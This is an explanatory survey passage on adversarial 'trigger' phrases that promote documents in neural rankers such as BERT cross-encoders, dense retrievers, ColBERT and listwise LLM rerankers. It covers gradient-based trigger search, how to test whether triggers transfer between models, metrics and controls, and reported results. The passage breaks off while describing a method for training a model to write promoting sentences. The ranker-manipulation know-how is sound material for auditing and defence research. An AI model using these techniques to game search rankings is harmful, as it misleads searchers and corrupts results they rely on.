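# Whether a phrase that promotes documents in one neural ranker also works on others

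## What a promoting phrase is and how different rankers score a document

A search engine uses a ranker to sort documents in response to a query. For a long time, the standard ranker was a formula that counts the words a query and a document share. Many systems now add neural rankers, which are language models trained to estimate how relevant a text is to a query. Neural rankers handle synonyms and paraphrases much better, but their weakness is that a few added words, sometimes unrelated to the query or the document, can move a document from the bottom of the results to near the top without making it more useful.

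A short string added to a document to promote it is a *trigger*. People usually find triggers using white-box access to a model, meaning access to its weights and gradients. That model is the *source ranker*. Few operators of real search systems give outsiders this access, so an attacker, or an auditor imitating one, wants to know whether the same string also promotes documents on another model, the *target ranker*. If it does, the trigger *transfers*. Whether a trigger transfers depends partly on how the two models compute a score from a query and a document, which varies a good deal between rankers.

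### Retrieving, then reranking

Running a large neural network over every document in a collection for every query would take far too long. *Multi-Stage Document Ranking with BERT* (Nogueira, Yang and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual solution, which is to rank in stages, each passing a shorter list to the next. In their system, a keyword formula called BM25 selects 1,000 candidates from 8.8 million passages. These go to a ranker built on BERT, a language model that turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a vector reflecting its context. This ranker scores all 1,000 and keeps the best 50, and a slower BERT model then puts those 50 in their final order.

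BM25 selects only candidates that share at least one word with the query, and the later stages reorder those candidates without adding any. A promoting phrase that works on a reranker therefore can't help a document that isn't among them.

BM25 itself is simple enough to write out. For a query $q$ and a document $d$ it adds up one contribution per query word $t$:

$$\mathrm{BM25}(q,d)=\sum_{t\in q}\log\frac{N-n_t+0.5}{n_t+0.5}\cdot\frac{tf_{t,d}}{k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|d|}{avdl}\right)+tf_{t,d}}$$

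Here $N$ is the number of documents in the collection, $n_t$ the number that contain $t$, $tf_{t,d}$ the count of $t$ in $d$, $|d|$ the document's length and $avdl$ the average length. The logarithm gives rare words more weight. The fraction rises with each repetition of a word but never reaches 1. In a document of average length with $k_1=1.2$, one occurrence gives 0.45, two give 0.63 and ten give 0.89. The parameter $b$ sets how much length counts against a document. At $b=0.75$, a document twice the average length gets 0.32 for a single occurrence instead of 0.45. Words outside the query affect the score only through $|d|$, so a trigger made entirely of such words cannot raise a BM25 score.

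### Cross-encoders: monoBERT and monoT5

A cross-encoder takes the query and the document together as one input. In monoBERT, the first of the two BERT models in the pipeline above, the input consists of a special marker, the query, a separator and the document, up to 512 tokens in total. At every layer, each token's vector draws on all the other tokens, so the query and document interact from the first layer. After the last layer, a one-layer network takes the marker's vector and outputs the probability that the document is relevant. The system sorts documents by this probability.

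In this design, a trigger can change the vectors of every query word and every document word, and it can do so differently for each query. The second model in the pipeline, duoBERT, takes the query with two candidates at once and estimates which is more relevant, so 50 candidates require 2,450 ordered comparisons. A document's rank then depends on the text of the other candidates as well as its own.

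monoT5 does a similar job by generating a word. T5 is a model that takes text as input and produces text as output, and Nogueira, Jiang and Lin (2020), in *Document Ranking with a Pretrained Sequence-to-Sequence Model*, gave it inputs of a fixed form: "Query:", the query, "Document:", the document, and finally "Relevant:". They trained it to continue with "true" or "false". At search time they take the model's raw scores for those two words, $z_{true}$ and $z_{false}$, and compute

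$$s(q,d)=\frac{e^{z_{true}}}{e^{z_{true}}+e^{z_{false}}}$$

The ranking depends only on the difference between the two raw scores, so a trigger that raises both by the same amount has no effect. This matters in practice, since retrieval quality fell almost to zero when Nogueira and colleagues sorted by $z_{true}$ alone.

They also split documents too long for the model into overlapping passages of ten sentences, scored every passage and gave each document its best passage's score. A trigger therefore has to work in only one passage, wherever it is in the document. If a BERT ranker instead cuts off the end of a long document, a trigger placed late may never reach the model.

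BERT-large and T5-large are similarly accurate rankers. On the MS MARCO passage collection, built from Bing queries, BERT-large reached a mean reciprocal rank of 0.372 and T5-large 0.383 (the measure would be 1 if the relevant passage always came first). Similar accuracy on ordinary documents is weak evidence of a shared weakness, because two models that agree about natural text can still disagree about a string of tokens that no one would write.

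### Bi-encoders and ColBERT

A bi-encoder, also called a dense retriever, keeps query and document apart until the very end. Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, use two separate BERT networks, $E_Q$ for questions and $E_P$ for passages. Each produces one vector of 768 numbers, and the score is their dot product:

$$s(q,d)=E_Q(q)^\top E_P(d)$$

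In their example, the vectors can match a question about the "bad guy" in *The Lord of the Rings* to a passage calling Sauron a "villain". The passage vectors do not depend on the question, so the system can compute all 21 million in advance and only look up near neighbours when a question arrives.

Encoding queries and documents separately limits triggers in a way that cross-encoders do not. Adding a trigger $x$ to a document $d$, written $d\oplus x$, shifts the document's vector by $\delta=E_P(d\oplus x)-E_P(d)$, which is the same for every query. The score for a query $q$ then changes by $E_Q(q)^\top\delta$, so the average gain over many queries is the dot product of $\delta$ with the average query vector. A trigger can therefore raise the score for many queries if their vectors share a common direction, but if the vectors point in very different directions, a shift that helps with one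 query hurts with another. A trigger found on a cross-encoder may have worked by interacting with the query's own words, which it cannot do when the document is encoded separately.

ColBERT sits between the two designs. Khattab and Zaharia (2020), in *ColBERT*, encode the query and the document separately but keep a vector for every token instead of one for the whole text. Each query token then looks for its best match in the document, and the score is the sum of these best matches:

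$$s(q,d)=\sum_{i}\max_{j}\; E_{q_i}\cdot E_{d_j}$$

All vectors have length one, so each product is a cosine similarity. *A model and package for German ColBERT* (2025) explains that the rule becomes plain keyword matching if the similarity is replaced with 1 for identical words and 0 otherwise. *SmallReason-ColBERT* (2026) still takes the rule as the standard score before adding weights for the query tokens.

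Because each query token counts only its maximum similarity to any document token, adding a trigger could never lower the score if the document's other vectors stayed the same. Each query token would keep its old best match or find a better one. In practice the trigger also shifts the vectors of the words around it, so the score can fall. Khattab and Zaharia pad short queries with placeholder tokens that count in the sum like real words, so a trigger can also match tokens the user didn't type. They also discard the document's punctuation vectors, so a punctuation mark in a trigger can affect the score only by changing the vectors of its neighbours.

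### LLM rerankers that output an order

A large language model can score documents one at a time, much as monoT5 does. The method in *Is ChatGPT Good at Search?* (2023), often called RankGPT, instead ranks a group of passages together. The prompt contains the query and the numbered passages, and the model replies with only the numbers in order of relevance, such as 2 > 3 > 1, so no passage gets its own score.

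A hundred passages did not fit into one prompt for the models of the time, so the method used a sliding window. With a window of 20 and a step of 10, the model first orders the passages at ranks 81 to 100. It then orders the top ten of those together with the passages at ranks 71 to 80, and continues up the list for nine windows in all. A document that starts at rank 95 must rank in the top half of eight windows in a row to reach the final one, against new passages each time. A trigger whose effect depends on the surrounding passages could easily fail in one of these windows.

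*Rank-without-GPT* (2023) compared positions before and after reranking and found many ordinary relevant passages "trapped" near where they began, having moved up only within one window or the next. But the passages the listwise reranker ranked highest came from a wider range of starting positions than those ranked highest by a model that scored each passage separately, so the window slows some documents and lets others move far. A single pass only partly sorts the list, and *RankLLM* (2025), a software package for reranking with language models, notes that a complete sort takes repeated passes. A trigger's effect may therefore depend on how many passes the target ranker makes.

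### Query-specific and universal triggers

Let $\Phi(q,d)$ be whatever score the source ranker assigns. A *query-specific trigger* maximises that score for one query, and in the strictest version for one document as well:

$$x^*=\arg\max_{x}\;\Phi(q,\,d\oplus x)$$

A *universal trigger* maximises the average over a set $\mathcal{D}$ of query-document pairs:

$$x^*=\arg\max_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{(q,d)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\Phi(q,\,d\oplus x)\right]$$

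In both cases the searcher fixes the number of tokens in advance. The searcher can copy words from the query under the first objective but mostly cannot under the second, because no short string contains the words of hundreds of queries.

The second formula averages scores, but people care about ranks. A large gain on a few pairs can outweigh small losses on many. The same score gain can also move a document past thirty other documents when their scores are close together, or past none when they are far apart. Neither objective includes a second model, so any transfer is a by-product. A listwise LLM reranker has no $\Phi$ to maximise, so someone searching for a phrase would need a substitute, such as the probability that the model ranks the edited document first.

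The universal objective comes from work on other language tasks. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) looked for short strings that would push a model towards a chosen output when added to any input.

Tokens are discrete, so a searcher cannot adjust a trigger smoothly, and there are too many combinations to try them all. The usual shortcut comes from *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017). The searcher starts with placeholder tokens, runs the model once and computes the gradient of the score $\Phi$ with respect to $e_i$, the vector of the token in position $i$. The expression $(e_v-e_i)^\top\nabla_{e_i}\Phi$ then estimates how much the score would change if token $v$, with vector $e_v$, took that place. One backward pass yields this estimate for the whole vocabulary. The searcher tests the most promising candidates on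 the actual model, keeps several partial triggers at once (beam search), and repeats until the score stops improving. For a universal trigger, the searcher averages the gradient over a batch of examples.

Wallace and colleagues also tried their triggers on models they had not searched on, with uneven results. One task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The single word "nobody", found by searching on two models, cut a third model's accuracy from about 91% to 0.5% on examples where the sentence did follow. This was a fairly easy case for transfer, because the third model had the same architecture as one of the first two, with different word vectors. In question answering, a trigger for "why" questions succeeded 31.6% of the time on its source model and 49.7% on a model with different word vectors. A trigger for "who" questions fell from 48.3% to 4.2% between the same two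 models.

### The first universal triggers for text ranking

Wang, Lyu and Anand (2022), in *BERT Rankers are Brittle*, applied the universal trigger to text ranking. They trained two BERT-base cross-encoders, one on ClueWeb09, a collection of web pages, and one on the much shorter MS MARCO passages. They added five tokens to the start of each ClueWeb09 document they edited and three to the start of each MS MARCO passage. They used 200 queries for ClueWeb09, and 1,000 development queries and 200 from the TREC Deep Learning test set for MS MARCO. Each query had a list of 100 candidates, and to test promotion they edited ten documents drawn at random from the lower half.

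They report each move as a share of the largest move possible. A document at rank 75 can rise 74 places, so a value of 0.5 means a rise of 37. (The formula they print has the denominator for demotion, the number of places below the document. For promotion it has to be the number of places above.) Their bar chart gives these averages for promotion:

| Ranker trained on | Tokens added | Universal trigger | Query-specific trigger |
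|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO | 3 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| ClueWeb09 | 5 | 0.63 | 0.81 |

The universal trigger would move a document from rank 75 to about rank 9 on MS MARCO and 28 on ClueWeb09. The query-specific triggers would move it to about 3 and 15, respectively. The same number of random tokens, also placed at the front, moved documents far less, so the effect depends on which tokens are added. Wang and colleagues attribute the weaker results on ClueWeb09 to its longer documents, in which a few tokens make up a smaller part of the input.

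The five universal promoting tokens for ClueWeb09 were "hinduism" (misspelt in the paper), "earthquakes", "childbirth", "tornadoes" and "Wikipedia", which are unrelated to most of the queries. Wang and colleagues rejected the obvious explanation that such words go along with relevance in the training data, because the words were not frequent in the collection and carried little information about which documents were relevant. Why these words promote documents remained unexplained.

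About half of the promoting tokens in the query-specific triggers were words from the query, which Wang and colleagues treat as a sanity check on the search method. This is consistent with an experiment described in *Explainable Information Retrieval* (Anand, Lyu and colleagues, 2022), in which document words were deleted one at a time. The BERT ranker's score depended on only a few words in each document, often exact matches with the query. In an older neural ranker built on convolutions, the words that mattered most were much more loosely related to the query. If different architectures rely on different words, a trigger fitted to one may not work on another. The other half of the query-specific tokens included words that recurred across unrelated queries, especially "tornadoes" and "hurricane", so even triggers made for a single query are not entirely specific to it.

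The universal trigger fell short of the query-specific triggers by 0.18 in promotion and 0.02 in demotion on ClueWeb09, and by 0.08 and 0.13 on MS MARCO. Promotion can benefit from query words, which a universal trigger has to do without. This could explain the larger promotion gap on ClueWeb09, but it can't be the only factor, because the demotion gap was larger on MS MARCO.

The trigger's length and position both affected the results on ClueWeb09. One token produced about 46% of the maximum shift and seven produced more than 90%, so adding more gained little. Tokens at the start of the document had a much larger effect than the same number in the middle, at the end or in random places. Wang and colleagues suspect that BERT rankers treat opening words as more relevant, but they did not test this. If they are right, the attack depends on the trigger's position as well as its wording, and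 a ranker that doesn't favor opening words could resist the same trigger in the same place.

Wang and colleagues optimised the universal trigger over the entire query set and describe no separate queries for testing it, whereas Wallace and colleagues searched for triggers on one part of their data and tested them on another. The values of 0.89 and 0.63 may therefore overstate the trigger's effect on new queries. Wang and colleagues also labelled every document in the lower half of the list "non-relevant", so some of the promoted documents may have deserved a higher rank.

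The paper contains almost nothing on whether triggers transfer between rankers. Some promoting tokens recurred on both datasets, many related to nature, religion, ethnicity or medicine, which suggests that two rankers built on the same pretrained BERT may share weaknesses. But the paper reports no test of one ranker's trigger on the other, or on T5, a bi-encoder, ColBERT or an LLM reranker. Wang and colleagues left "more diverse models" to future work. Their experiments show that universal promoting triggers exist for BERT cross-encoders, but not whether "tornadoes" would promote a document on any other kind of model.

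## How to set up a transfer test

The easy part of testing whether "tornadoes" also promotes documents on a second ranker is adding the word to some documents, ranking them again and counting how many rise. Most of the work goes into interpreting the count, which means little by itself. Some of those documents would have risen with any word added, and a trigger that fails may have failed because of the new ranker's training data, its network or its way of reading long documents.

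### Choosing source and target rankers

If a trigger found on monoBERT has no effect on monoT5, the cause could be the rankers' different backbones (the pretrained networks they build on), input formats or ways of handling long documents. A tester who can train rankers learns more by changing one thing at a time. If the source is a BERT cross-encoder trained on MS MARCO, the tester can isolate the effect of the backbone by training a cross-encoder on the same data from ELECTRA, another pretrained network. Training a BERT cross-encoder on a different collection isolates the effect of the training data, and training a BERT bi-encoder on MS MARCO isolates the effect of the architecture.

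It is also worth training the source ranker a second time with only the random starting weights changed. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) tested whether two source classifiers that differed only in their starting weights agreed on which adversarial examples (inputs altered to cause an error) would transfer. When examples that fooled no target were excluded, the two agreed 27% of the time, and 14% when the attack aimed at one particular wrong answer. If rankers behave similarly, a single training run is weak evidence about a whole type of source model.

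Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, studied a different task, telling real images from manipulated ones. They trained 60 detectors, one for each combination of six backbones, two kinds of pretraining and five sets of training data, and tested all 3,540 ordered pairs of different models. Simple averages over these pairs can mislead, because pairs that share a backbone may differ from other pairs in other ways. The researchers therefore compared pairs with and without a shared backbone only where the pretraining and training data matched on each side.

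With one attack method, sharing the exact backbone raised the success rate most, by 22 percentage points. With the other, shared pretraining added 21 points and shared training data 19, both more than a shared backbone did. These results come from small changes to pixels and may not hold for words added to documents. But they are a good reason to try more than one search method before concluding that, say, the backbone determines whether triggers transfer.

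In the same study, the two attacks succeeded 7% and 20% of the time, averaged over source models. An attacker who could pick the best source and attack for each image would have succeeded 64% of the time, even without any source that shared the target's backbone or contained its full training data. But that choice requires knowing how the target responded, so the 64% doesn't estimate how often a single trigger fixed in advance would succeed.

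### Queries, documents and a frozen trigger

Testing a universal trigger requires three separate sets of queries. The tester uses the first to search for triggers, the second to choose among the candidates and decide where to place them, and the third for the final test on both rankers.

Held-out queries can still be unrepresentative. In *Led to Mislead*, Bigdeli, Khosrojerdi and colleagues (2026) trained language models to write promoting sentences. Of 1,000 sampled queries, 875 yielded at least one edit strong enough for their training data. They trained on 800 of these and tested on the other 75 and the 125 that had yielded none. Those 125 queries make up 62.5% of the test set but only 12.5% of the original sample, so the results probably understate success on an ordinary query.

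The choice of documents matters at least as much. For each query, Bigdeli and colleagues had their main ranker reorder 1,000 BM25 candidates, then took one document from each band of ten ranks between 51 and 100, plus the bottom five. Reporting the two groups separately is good practice, but the ranks come from only one ranker. A document ranked 998 by one model may be ranked 700 by another, and documents picked for an extreme rank on the source ranker will usually have a less extreme rank on the target. Choosing documents by BM25 rank avoids favouring either neural ranker. Another option is to keep only documents that start in the same band on both, though this drops the documents on which the two rankers disagree most.

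The edited document should replace the original in the candidate list, as it does in Karmakar, Saha and colleagues (2026), *One Word is Enough*. If both stay in, they compete for rank. Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Adversarial Attacks on Sequence-to-Sequence Relevance Models*, had this problem with BM25. Their software ignored two of the added words as too common, which left the edited document as a duplicate of the original, and the tie-break moved it down by 2.4 places on average. A tester should therefore choose a rule for breaking ties before starting.

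Finally, the trigger's wording, its position in the document and the number of times it appears must all be chosen on the source ranker and kept the same on the target. Parry and colleagues tried three positions and one to five repetitions and reported the best setting for each model. This shows whether some setting works on each model, but not whether a setting chosen on one model works on another.

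The tester should keep the visible text of the phrase fixed across models, because BERT and T5 split text into tokens differently. A string of three tokens for one model may be six for the other. A search on BERT can also produce word fragments that become different tokens when BERT rereads the finished text, so the tester has to use the text to measure the success rate on the source model too.

### What the measures count

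Let $r$ be the rank of the original document on some ranker and $r'$ its rank after the edit, with 1 as the top. Over a set $P$ of query-document pairs, Parry and colleagues define the success rate and the mean rank change as

$$\mathrm{SR}=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{P}\mathbf{1}[r'<r]\qquad\qquad \mathrm{MRC}=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{P}(r-r')$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

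The success rate counts a rise of one place the same as a rise of 900, so it is nearly useless for documents at the bottom of a long list. If an edit changes a document's score at random, a document in the middle falls about as often as it rises, but the last document can only rise or stay. PRADA, a method that swaps words for synonyms, raised 74% of the bottom documents in Bigdeli and colleagues' main test but brought none into the top ten.

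Low-ranked documents are not always the easiest to move, though. When Karmakar and colleagues added a single query-related word to documents in lists of 100, those at roughly ranks 40 to 80 rose most often. *PRADA* (2022), which introduced the synonym method, reports success rates of 84.5% at ranks 11 to 20 and 87.5% at ranks 91 to 100, both low for that method. Both papers suggest that the lowest documents are too far from the query's subject for a small edit to help. No general correction for starting rank is safe, so the tester has to report results by band of starting rank on the ranker in question.

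Studies also define success differently. In *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), an attack on a listwise LLM reranker succeeds only if the edited document is ranked first. A 30% success rate by that standard may be a much stronger result than 80% by the formula above.

The mean rank change measures how far documents move, but a few large moves can dominate it. If nine documents fall ten places and one rises 900, the mean is +81. In a less extreme real case, Parry and colleagues added "true" to documents for the smallest version of monoT5 and found an average rise of one place, although fewer than half of the documents rose. The mean also depends on the length of the list and on where documents start on the target. A rise of 60 places is more impressive among 100 candidates than among 1,000. Bigdeli and colleagues report an average rise of 111.7 places on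 one target for documents picked at ranks 51 to 100, which was possible only because many of them started much lower on that target.

The share of the largest possible rise, which Wang and colleagues report, is called the normalised rank shift:

$$\mathrm{NRS}=\frac{r-r'}{r-1}$$

This makes lists of different lengths easier to compare, but it treats a move from rank 75 to 38 the same as one from 3 to 2. Falls have no matching limit, so a document that drops from rank 11 to 31 gets −2. The formula printed by Wang and colleagues takes the absolute value of the shift, so it counts a fall the same way as a rise. This is a particular problem for a random control, because random words that push half of the documents up and half down would get a clearly positive average instead of one near zero.

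Entry into the top ten is closer to what users see, but it misses a rise from rank 60 to 11. Bigdeli and colleagues define it as the share of documents in the top ten after the edit. That works on their main ranker, where every chosen document started below rank 50. On other rankers, some documents may already be in the top ten before the edit, and the tester should leave those out.

Retention is the success rate on the target divided by the success rate on the source:

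$$R=\frac{\mathrm{SR}_{target}}{\mathrm{SR}_{source}}$$

Retention can exceed 1. Wallace and colleagues' trigger for "why" questions had a retention of 1.57 on the second model, while their trigger for "who" questions had 0.09. A high value may mean only that the target ranker is easy to manipulate, and a low source success rate makes the ratio unstable. Retention also doesn't measure whether the trigger promotes the same documents on both rankers.

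### Three controls

Every ranker first has to rank the unedited documents, with the same candidates in each list. The tester needs these starting ranks to compute how far a document rises on the target ranker. Using the source ranker's starting ranks instead would count ordinary disagreement between the two rankers as an effect of the trigger.

The next control is random text of the same length in the same position. Wang and colleagues used random tokens this way on their source rankers, and a transfer test needs them on the target as well. One random string is not enough, because a phrase that looks neutral may be a strong trigger. Parry and colleagues paired the words they were testing with control phrases of the same token length, such as "information: baz" for "relevant: true". One of the controls, "information:", raised documents by 112 places on the smallest monoT5, compared with 13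 for "relevant:". Averaging over twenty or more random strings reduces the influence of any one string, and the spread of their results shows how unusual the real trigger's effect is.

A trigger found directly on the target gives an approximate upper bound on how well a transferred trigger can do. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) describes a measure for classifiers that divides the damage an attack made on the source does to the target by the damage from an attack made on the target itself. For rankers, the tester can divide success rates instead. Suppose a transferred trigger succeeds on 20% of documents. If a direct trigger succeeds on 25%, the transferred trigger does 80% as well, and the target is hard to manipulate with any short phrase. If a direct trigger succeeds on 90%, the transferred trigger does only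 about 22% as well, and the target is very vulnerable, but mostly to other phrases.

The comparison is fair only if both searches use the same number of tokens, the same queries and similar amounts of computation. Even then the bound is approximate, because the search tests only a small fraction of the possible strings and may miss better ones. For a commercial LLM reranker whose gradients outsiders can't access, the tester has to search by trial and error, so a weak result may reflect a weak search.

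### An invented example

The following numbers are invented. A tester adds one frozen trigger to 100 documents and ranks each on both rankers.

| | Rises on target | Does not rise on target | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises on source | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| Does not rise on source | 4 | 56 | 60 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Random tokens of the same length raise 5 of the 100 documents on the source and 10 on the target.

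Retention is 20/40 = 0.50, so across all documents, the trigger succeeds half as often on the target as on the source. This number is useful for comparing the overall risk to two search systems.

Of the 40 documents that rose on the source, 16 also rose on the target, a rate of 40%. This rate matters to an attacker who tests edits on a private copy of a model and publishes only those that work there. Gu and colleagues call it the fooling rate and describe it as the most popular measure of transfer, so a published "transfer rate" may well mean this rather than the 20% success rate over all documents.

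The gap between 0.40 and 0.20 shows that success on the source helps predict success on the target. If the two outcomes were unrelated, about 8 documents would have risen on both rankers instead of 16. The association could come from a weakness that both models share or from documents that are easy to move. A document with many close competitors just above it on both rankers will rise after almost any small gain in score. Repeating the calculation without the documents that random tokens also raise is a partial check for the second explanation.

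Subtracting the control changes the picture more. The trigger beats random tokens by 35 documents on the source and by 10 on the target, so the adjusted retention is

$$\frac{20-10}{40-5}=\frac{10}{35}\approx 0.29$$

This measures how much of the trigger's advantage over arbitrary text carries over to the target. Random tokens do half as well as the trigger on the target but only an eighth as well on the source, so the unadjusted 0.50 looks too favourable. The relevant figure is 0.29 if the claim is that the trigger's particular wording transfers.

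### Sampling error

Ten documents edited for the same query are not ten independent observations, because a trigger that happens to suit the query can help all of them. Urbano, Lima and Hanjalic (2019), in *Statistical Significance Testing in Information Retrieval*, name the choice of queries as the main source of random noise in retrieval experiments. Deng, Knoblich and Lu (2018), in *Applying the Delta Method in Metric Analytics*, give the cost of ignoring such grouping: with $m$ documents per query and a correlation of $\rho$ between outcomes for the same query, the variance of the average grows by a factor of

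$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

Suppose the 100 documents in the invented example came from 10 queries, 10 per query, with $\rho=0.3$. If the documents were independent, the target success rate of 20% would have a standard error of 4 points. Correlation within queries multiplies the variance by 3.7, which raises the standard error to 7.7 points and widens the 95% interval from about 12–28% to 5–35%. Using one document for each of 100 queries would avoid this loss of precision, so adding queries is better than adding documents per query.

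In practice the groups are uneven and nobody knows $\rho$ in advance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for clustered standard errors that estimates the correlation from the data. On a reading test with many questions per passage, the clustered standard error was three times the naive one. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes an alternative for comparing several models at once, a regression that gives each group its own random offset.

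Retention needs a different formula, because its numerator and denominator come from the same queries. Let $X$ and $Y$ be each query's success rate on the source and the target, over $n$ queries with equal numbers of documents. The method that Deng and colleagues describe gives

$$\mathrm{SE}(R)\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}\,\bar X}\sqrt{s_Y^2-2R\,s_{XY}+R^2s_X^2}$$

where $\bar X$ is the average source success rate, $s_X^2$ and $s_Y^2$ are the variances and $s_{XY}$ is the covariance. With one document for each of 100 queries, the invented retention of 0.50 has a standard error of 0.09 and an interval of about 0.32 to 0.68. A tester who reports 0.50 from 100 documents has therefore not distinguished a trigger that keeps a third of its success from one that keeps two thirds. The approximation also fails when the source success rate is close to zero.

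To check whether the trigger works better than random tokens on the target, the tester can subtract the two success rates for each query and apply a paired t-test to the differences. Urbano and colleagues simulated retrieval experiments with 25, 50 and 100 queries and found that this test and a permutation test both kept false alarms at the intended rate. The permutation test randomly flips the sign of each query's difference many times to see how often chance produces an average as large. They advise against one common bootstrap test because its p-values tend to be too small. Their simulations used standard measures of search quality, so the advice may not hold as well for success rates near 0 or 1.

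Small samples cause the most trouble when few or no documents reach the top ten. If none of 43 documents does, each for a different query, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, although the true rate could be as high as 7%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against using intervals from the normal approximation with fewer than a few hundred data points. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a minimum of about 50 groups for clustered standard errors. Karmakar and colleagues' two test sets had 43 and 54 queries, close to that minimum.

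A study also samples triggers and target rankers, and adding queries doesn't make either sample larger. A test of one universal trigger covers only one string, however many queries it uses, and another run of the search might find a string that transfers much better or worse. Repeating the search several times, on source rankers trained from different starting weights, gives some idea of how much transfer varies. The number of target rankers matters too. *GYROval* notes that even with 11 to 20 models, tests meant to have a 5% false alarm rate have a rate of 8% to 12%. A study with one or two dense retrievers can report what happened on those retrievers, but it provides very little evidence about dense retrievers in general.

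## Triggers found on one cross-encoder and tried on other models

Four studies published between 2022 and 2026 tried to promote documents on the same cross-encoder, a version of MiniLM trained on MS MARCO. MiniLM is a small language model trained to imitate a larger one. The studies also chose their documents in similar ways, so their results are fairly easy to compare.

Bigdeli and colleagues (2026) tested the most varied set of rankers. They edited documents to rank higher on MiniLM, then ranked the edited documents with four other models. DistilRoBERTa and ELECTRA are also cross-encoders, trained on MS MARCO. Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B is a bi-encoder, which they used as a reranker without further training. RankZephyr is a listwise LLM reranker built on Mistral-7B, and they ran it with the same window and step as RankGPT.

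They took 200 queries each from MS MARCO, TREC Deep Learning 2019 and TREC Deep Learning 2020. For every query they edited five documents that MiniLM had ranked between 51 and 100, and five ranked between 996 and 1,000. Each percentage below therefore comes from 1,000 documents. The MS MARCO set has a far higher share of difficult queries than usual, so the two TREC sets better represent ordinary queries.

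### Gradient-found tokens on five rankers

One of the methods in the comparison is "Brittle-BERT", the name later papers give to Wang and colleagues' gradient search. Here it adds about 11 tokens to the start of a document. These are its results on TREC 2019 for the documents at ranks 51 to 100, with retention calculated relative to MiniLM:

| Ranker | Rose at all (%) | Retention | In top ten (%) | Retention | Mean rank change |
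|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 87.5 | – | 42.1 | – | +44.9 |
| DistilRoBERTa | 88.3 | 1.01 | 36.9 | 0.88 | +111.7 |
| ELECTRA | 88.6 | 1.01 | 48.3 | 1.15 | +102.7 |
| Qwen3-Embedding | 83.1 | 0.95 | 16.8 | 0.40 | +105.9 |
| RankZephyr | 40.5 | 0.46 | 3.7 | 0.09 | +6.4 |

The tokens work about as well on the other two cross-encoders as on MiniLM, whether success means any rise in rank or reaching the top ten. On Qwen3-Embedding, they keep nearly all of their success if any rise counts, but less than half if the document has to reach the top ten.

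Part of this difference probably comes from a missing control, since the tables have no rows for unedited documents or random tokens. The nearest substitute is PAT, a trigger method from *Order-Disorder* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2022), because it had almost no effect on MiniLM in this test. It raised 51.1% of the documents on MiniLM, with a mean change of −0.4 places. It raised 51.3% on DistilRoBERTa, 54.6% on ELECTRA, 63.3% on Qwen3-Embedding and 29.3% on RankZephyr.

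Subtracting PAT's rates from Brittle-BERT's gives an adjusted retention of 1.02, 0.93, 0.54 and 0.31 on those four rankers. The unadjusted 0.95 on Qwen3-Embedding is therefore misleading, since nearly two thirds of the documents there rise even with a string that does nothing on MiniLM. On RankZephyr, an ineffective edit raises fewer than a third of documents, perhaps because a listwise model often leaves a document where it was, so a 40.5% success rate is better than it looks. PAT is only a rough control because its strings are about half as long as Brittle-BERT's and it picks words to suit the query.

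The top-ten figures are less sensitive to this problem. After PAT's edits, at most 3.7% of documents were in the top ten on any ranker, so few can have started there. Subtracting PAT's rates gives top-ten retention of 0.88, 1.16, 0.36 and 0.08, close to the original values.

Ordering the rankers by mean rank change gives a completely different result: DistilRoBERTa is the easiest to manipulate, Qwen3-Embedding comes next, and MiniLM is fourth out of five. The documents have less room to rise on MiniLM, where they start at about rank 75, than on some of the other rankers, where they start much further down on average. Another method in the study raised the same documents by an average of 171.9 places on Qwen3-Embedding, so their average starting rank there was at least 173. Brittle-BERT raised them by 105.9 places, which is therefore at most 62% of the possible rise, compared with about 60%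 on MiniLM. Almost half of the documents remained outside the top 50 on Qwen3-Embedding.

The same effect works in reverse for the documents at the very bottom of MiniLM's list, which have the most room to rise on MiniLM because it ranked them last. Their mean rise is largest on MiniLM, at 848 places, followed by 601 on DistilRoBERTa, 571 on ELECTRA, 432 on Qwen3-Embedding and 307 on RankZephyr. Top-ten retention is 1.02 on DistilRoBERTa, 1.22 on ELECTRA, 0.20 on Qwen3-Embedding and 0.09 on RankZephyr, so the other two cross-encoders again look about as vulnerable as MiniLM.

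The results on the other queries are similar. For documents at ranks 51 to 100, top-ten retention on TREC 2020 is 0.90, 1.09, 0.41 and 0.11. On MS MARCO it is 1.25, 1.40, 0.48 and 0.05, but the MiniLM rate it is measured against is only 12.9%. ELECTRA had a higher top-ten rate than MiniLM on all three query sets, so the difference is unlikely to be noise.

The drops on Qwen3-Embedding and RankZephyr do not isolate the effect of architecture, because both models also differ from MiniLM in backbone, size and training data.

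These tokens were almost certainly query-specific. Bigdeli and colleagues do not say in their main text whether they searched for one trigger per query or a universal one. But they select documents the same way as Chen, He and colleagues, who ran Brittle-BERT separately for each query-document pair in *Towards Imperceptible Document Manipulations against Neural Ranking Models* (2023). For a query about the age at which one can wear a baby in a carrier, one of Chen and colleagues' triggers included the tokens "aged aged" and "worn wear". The retention of a universal trigger such as "tornadoes" could be quite different.

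### Sentences written for the query

The 2026 study's own method, CRAFT, adds a fluent sentence to the document. To build training data, Bigdeli and colleagues gave a language model the query, the document and the five top-ranked documents, and asked for sentences that might raise the document's rank. They inserted each sentence at several positions, reranked the modified documents with MiniLM, and had the language model revise its best attempts for up to five rounds. They then trained another language model on the most successful sentences, and trained it further to prefer sentences that moved the document into the top ten over those that just missed.

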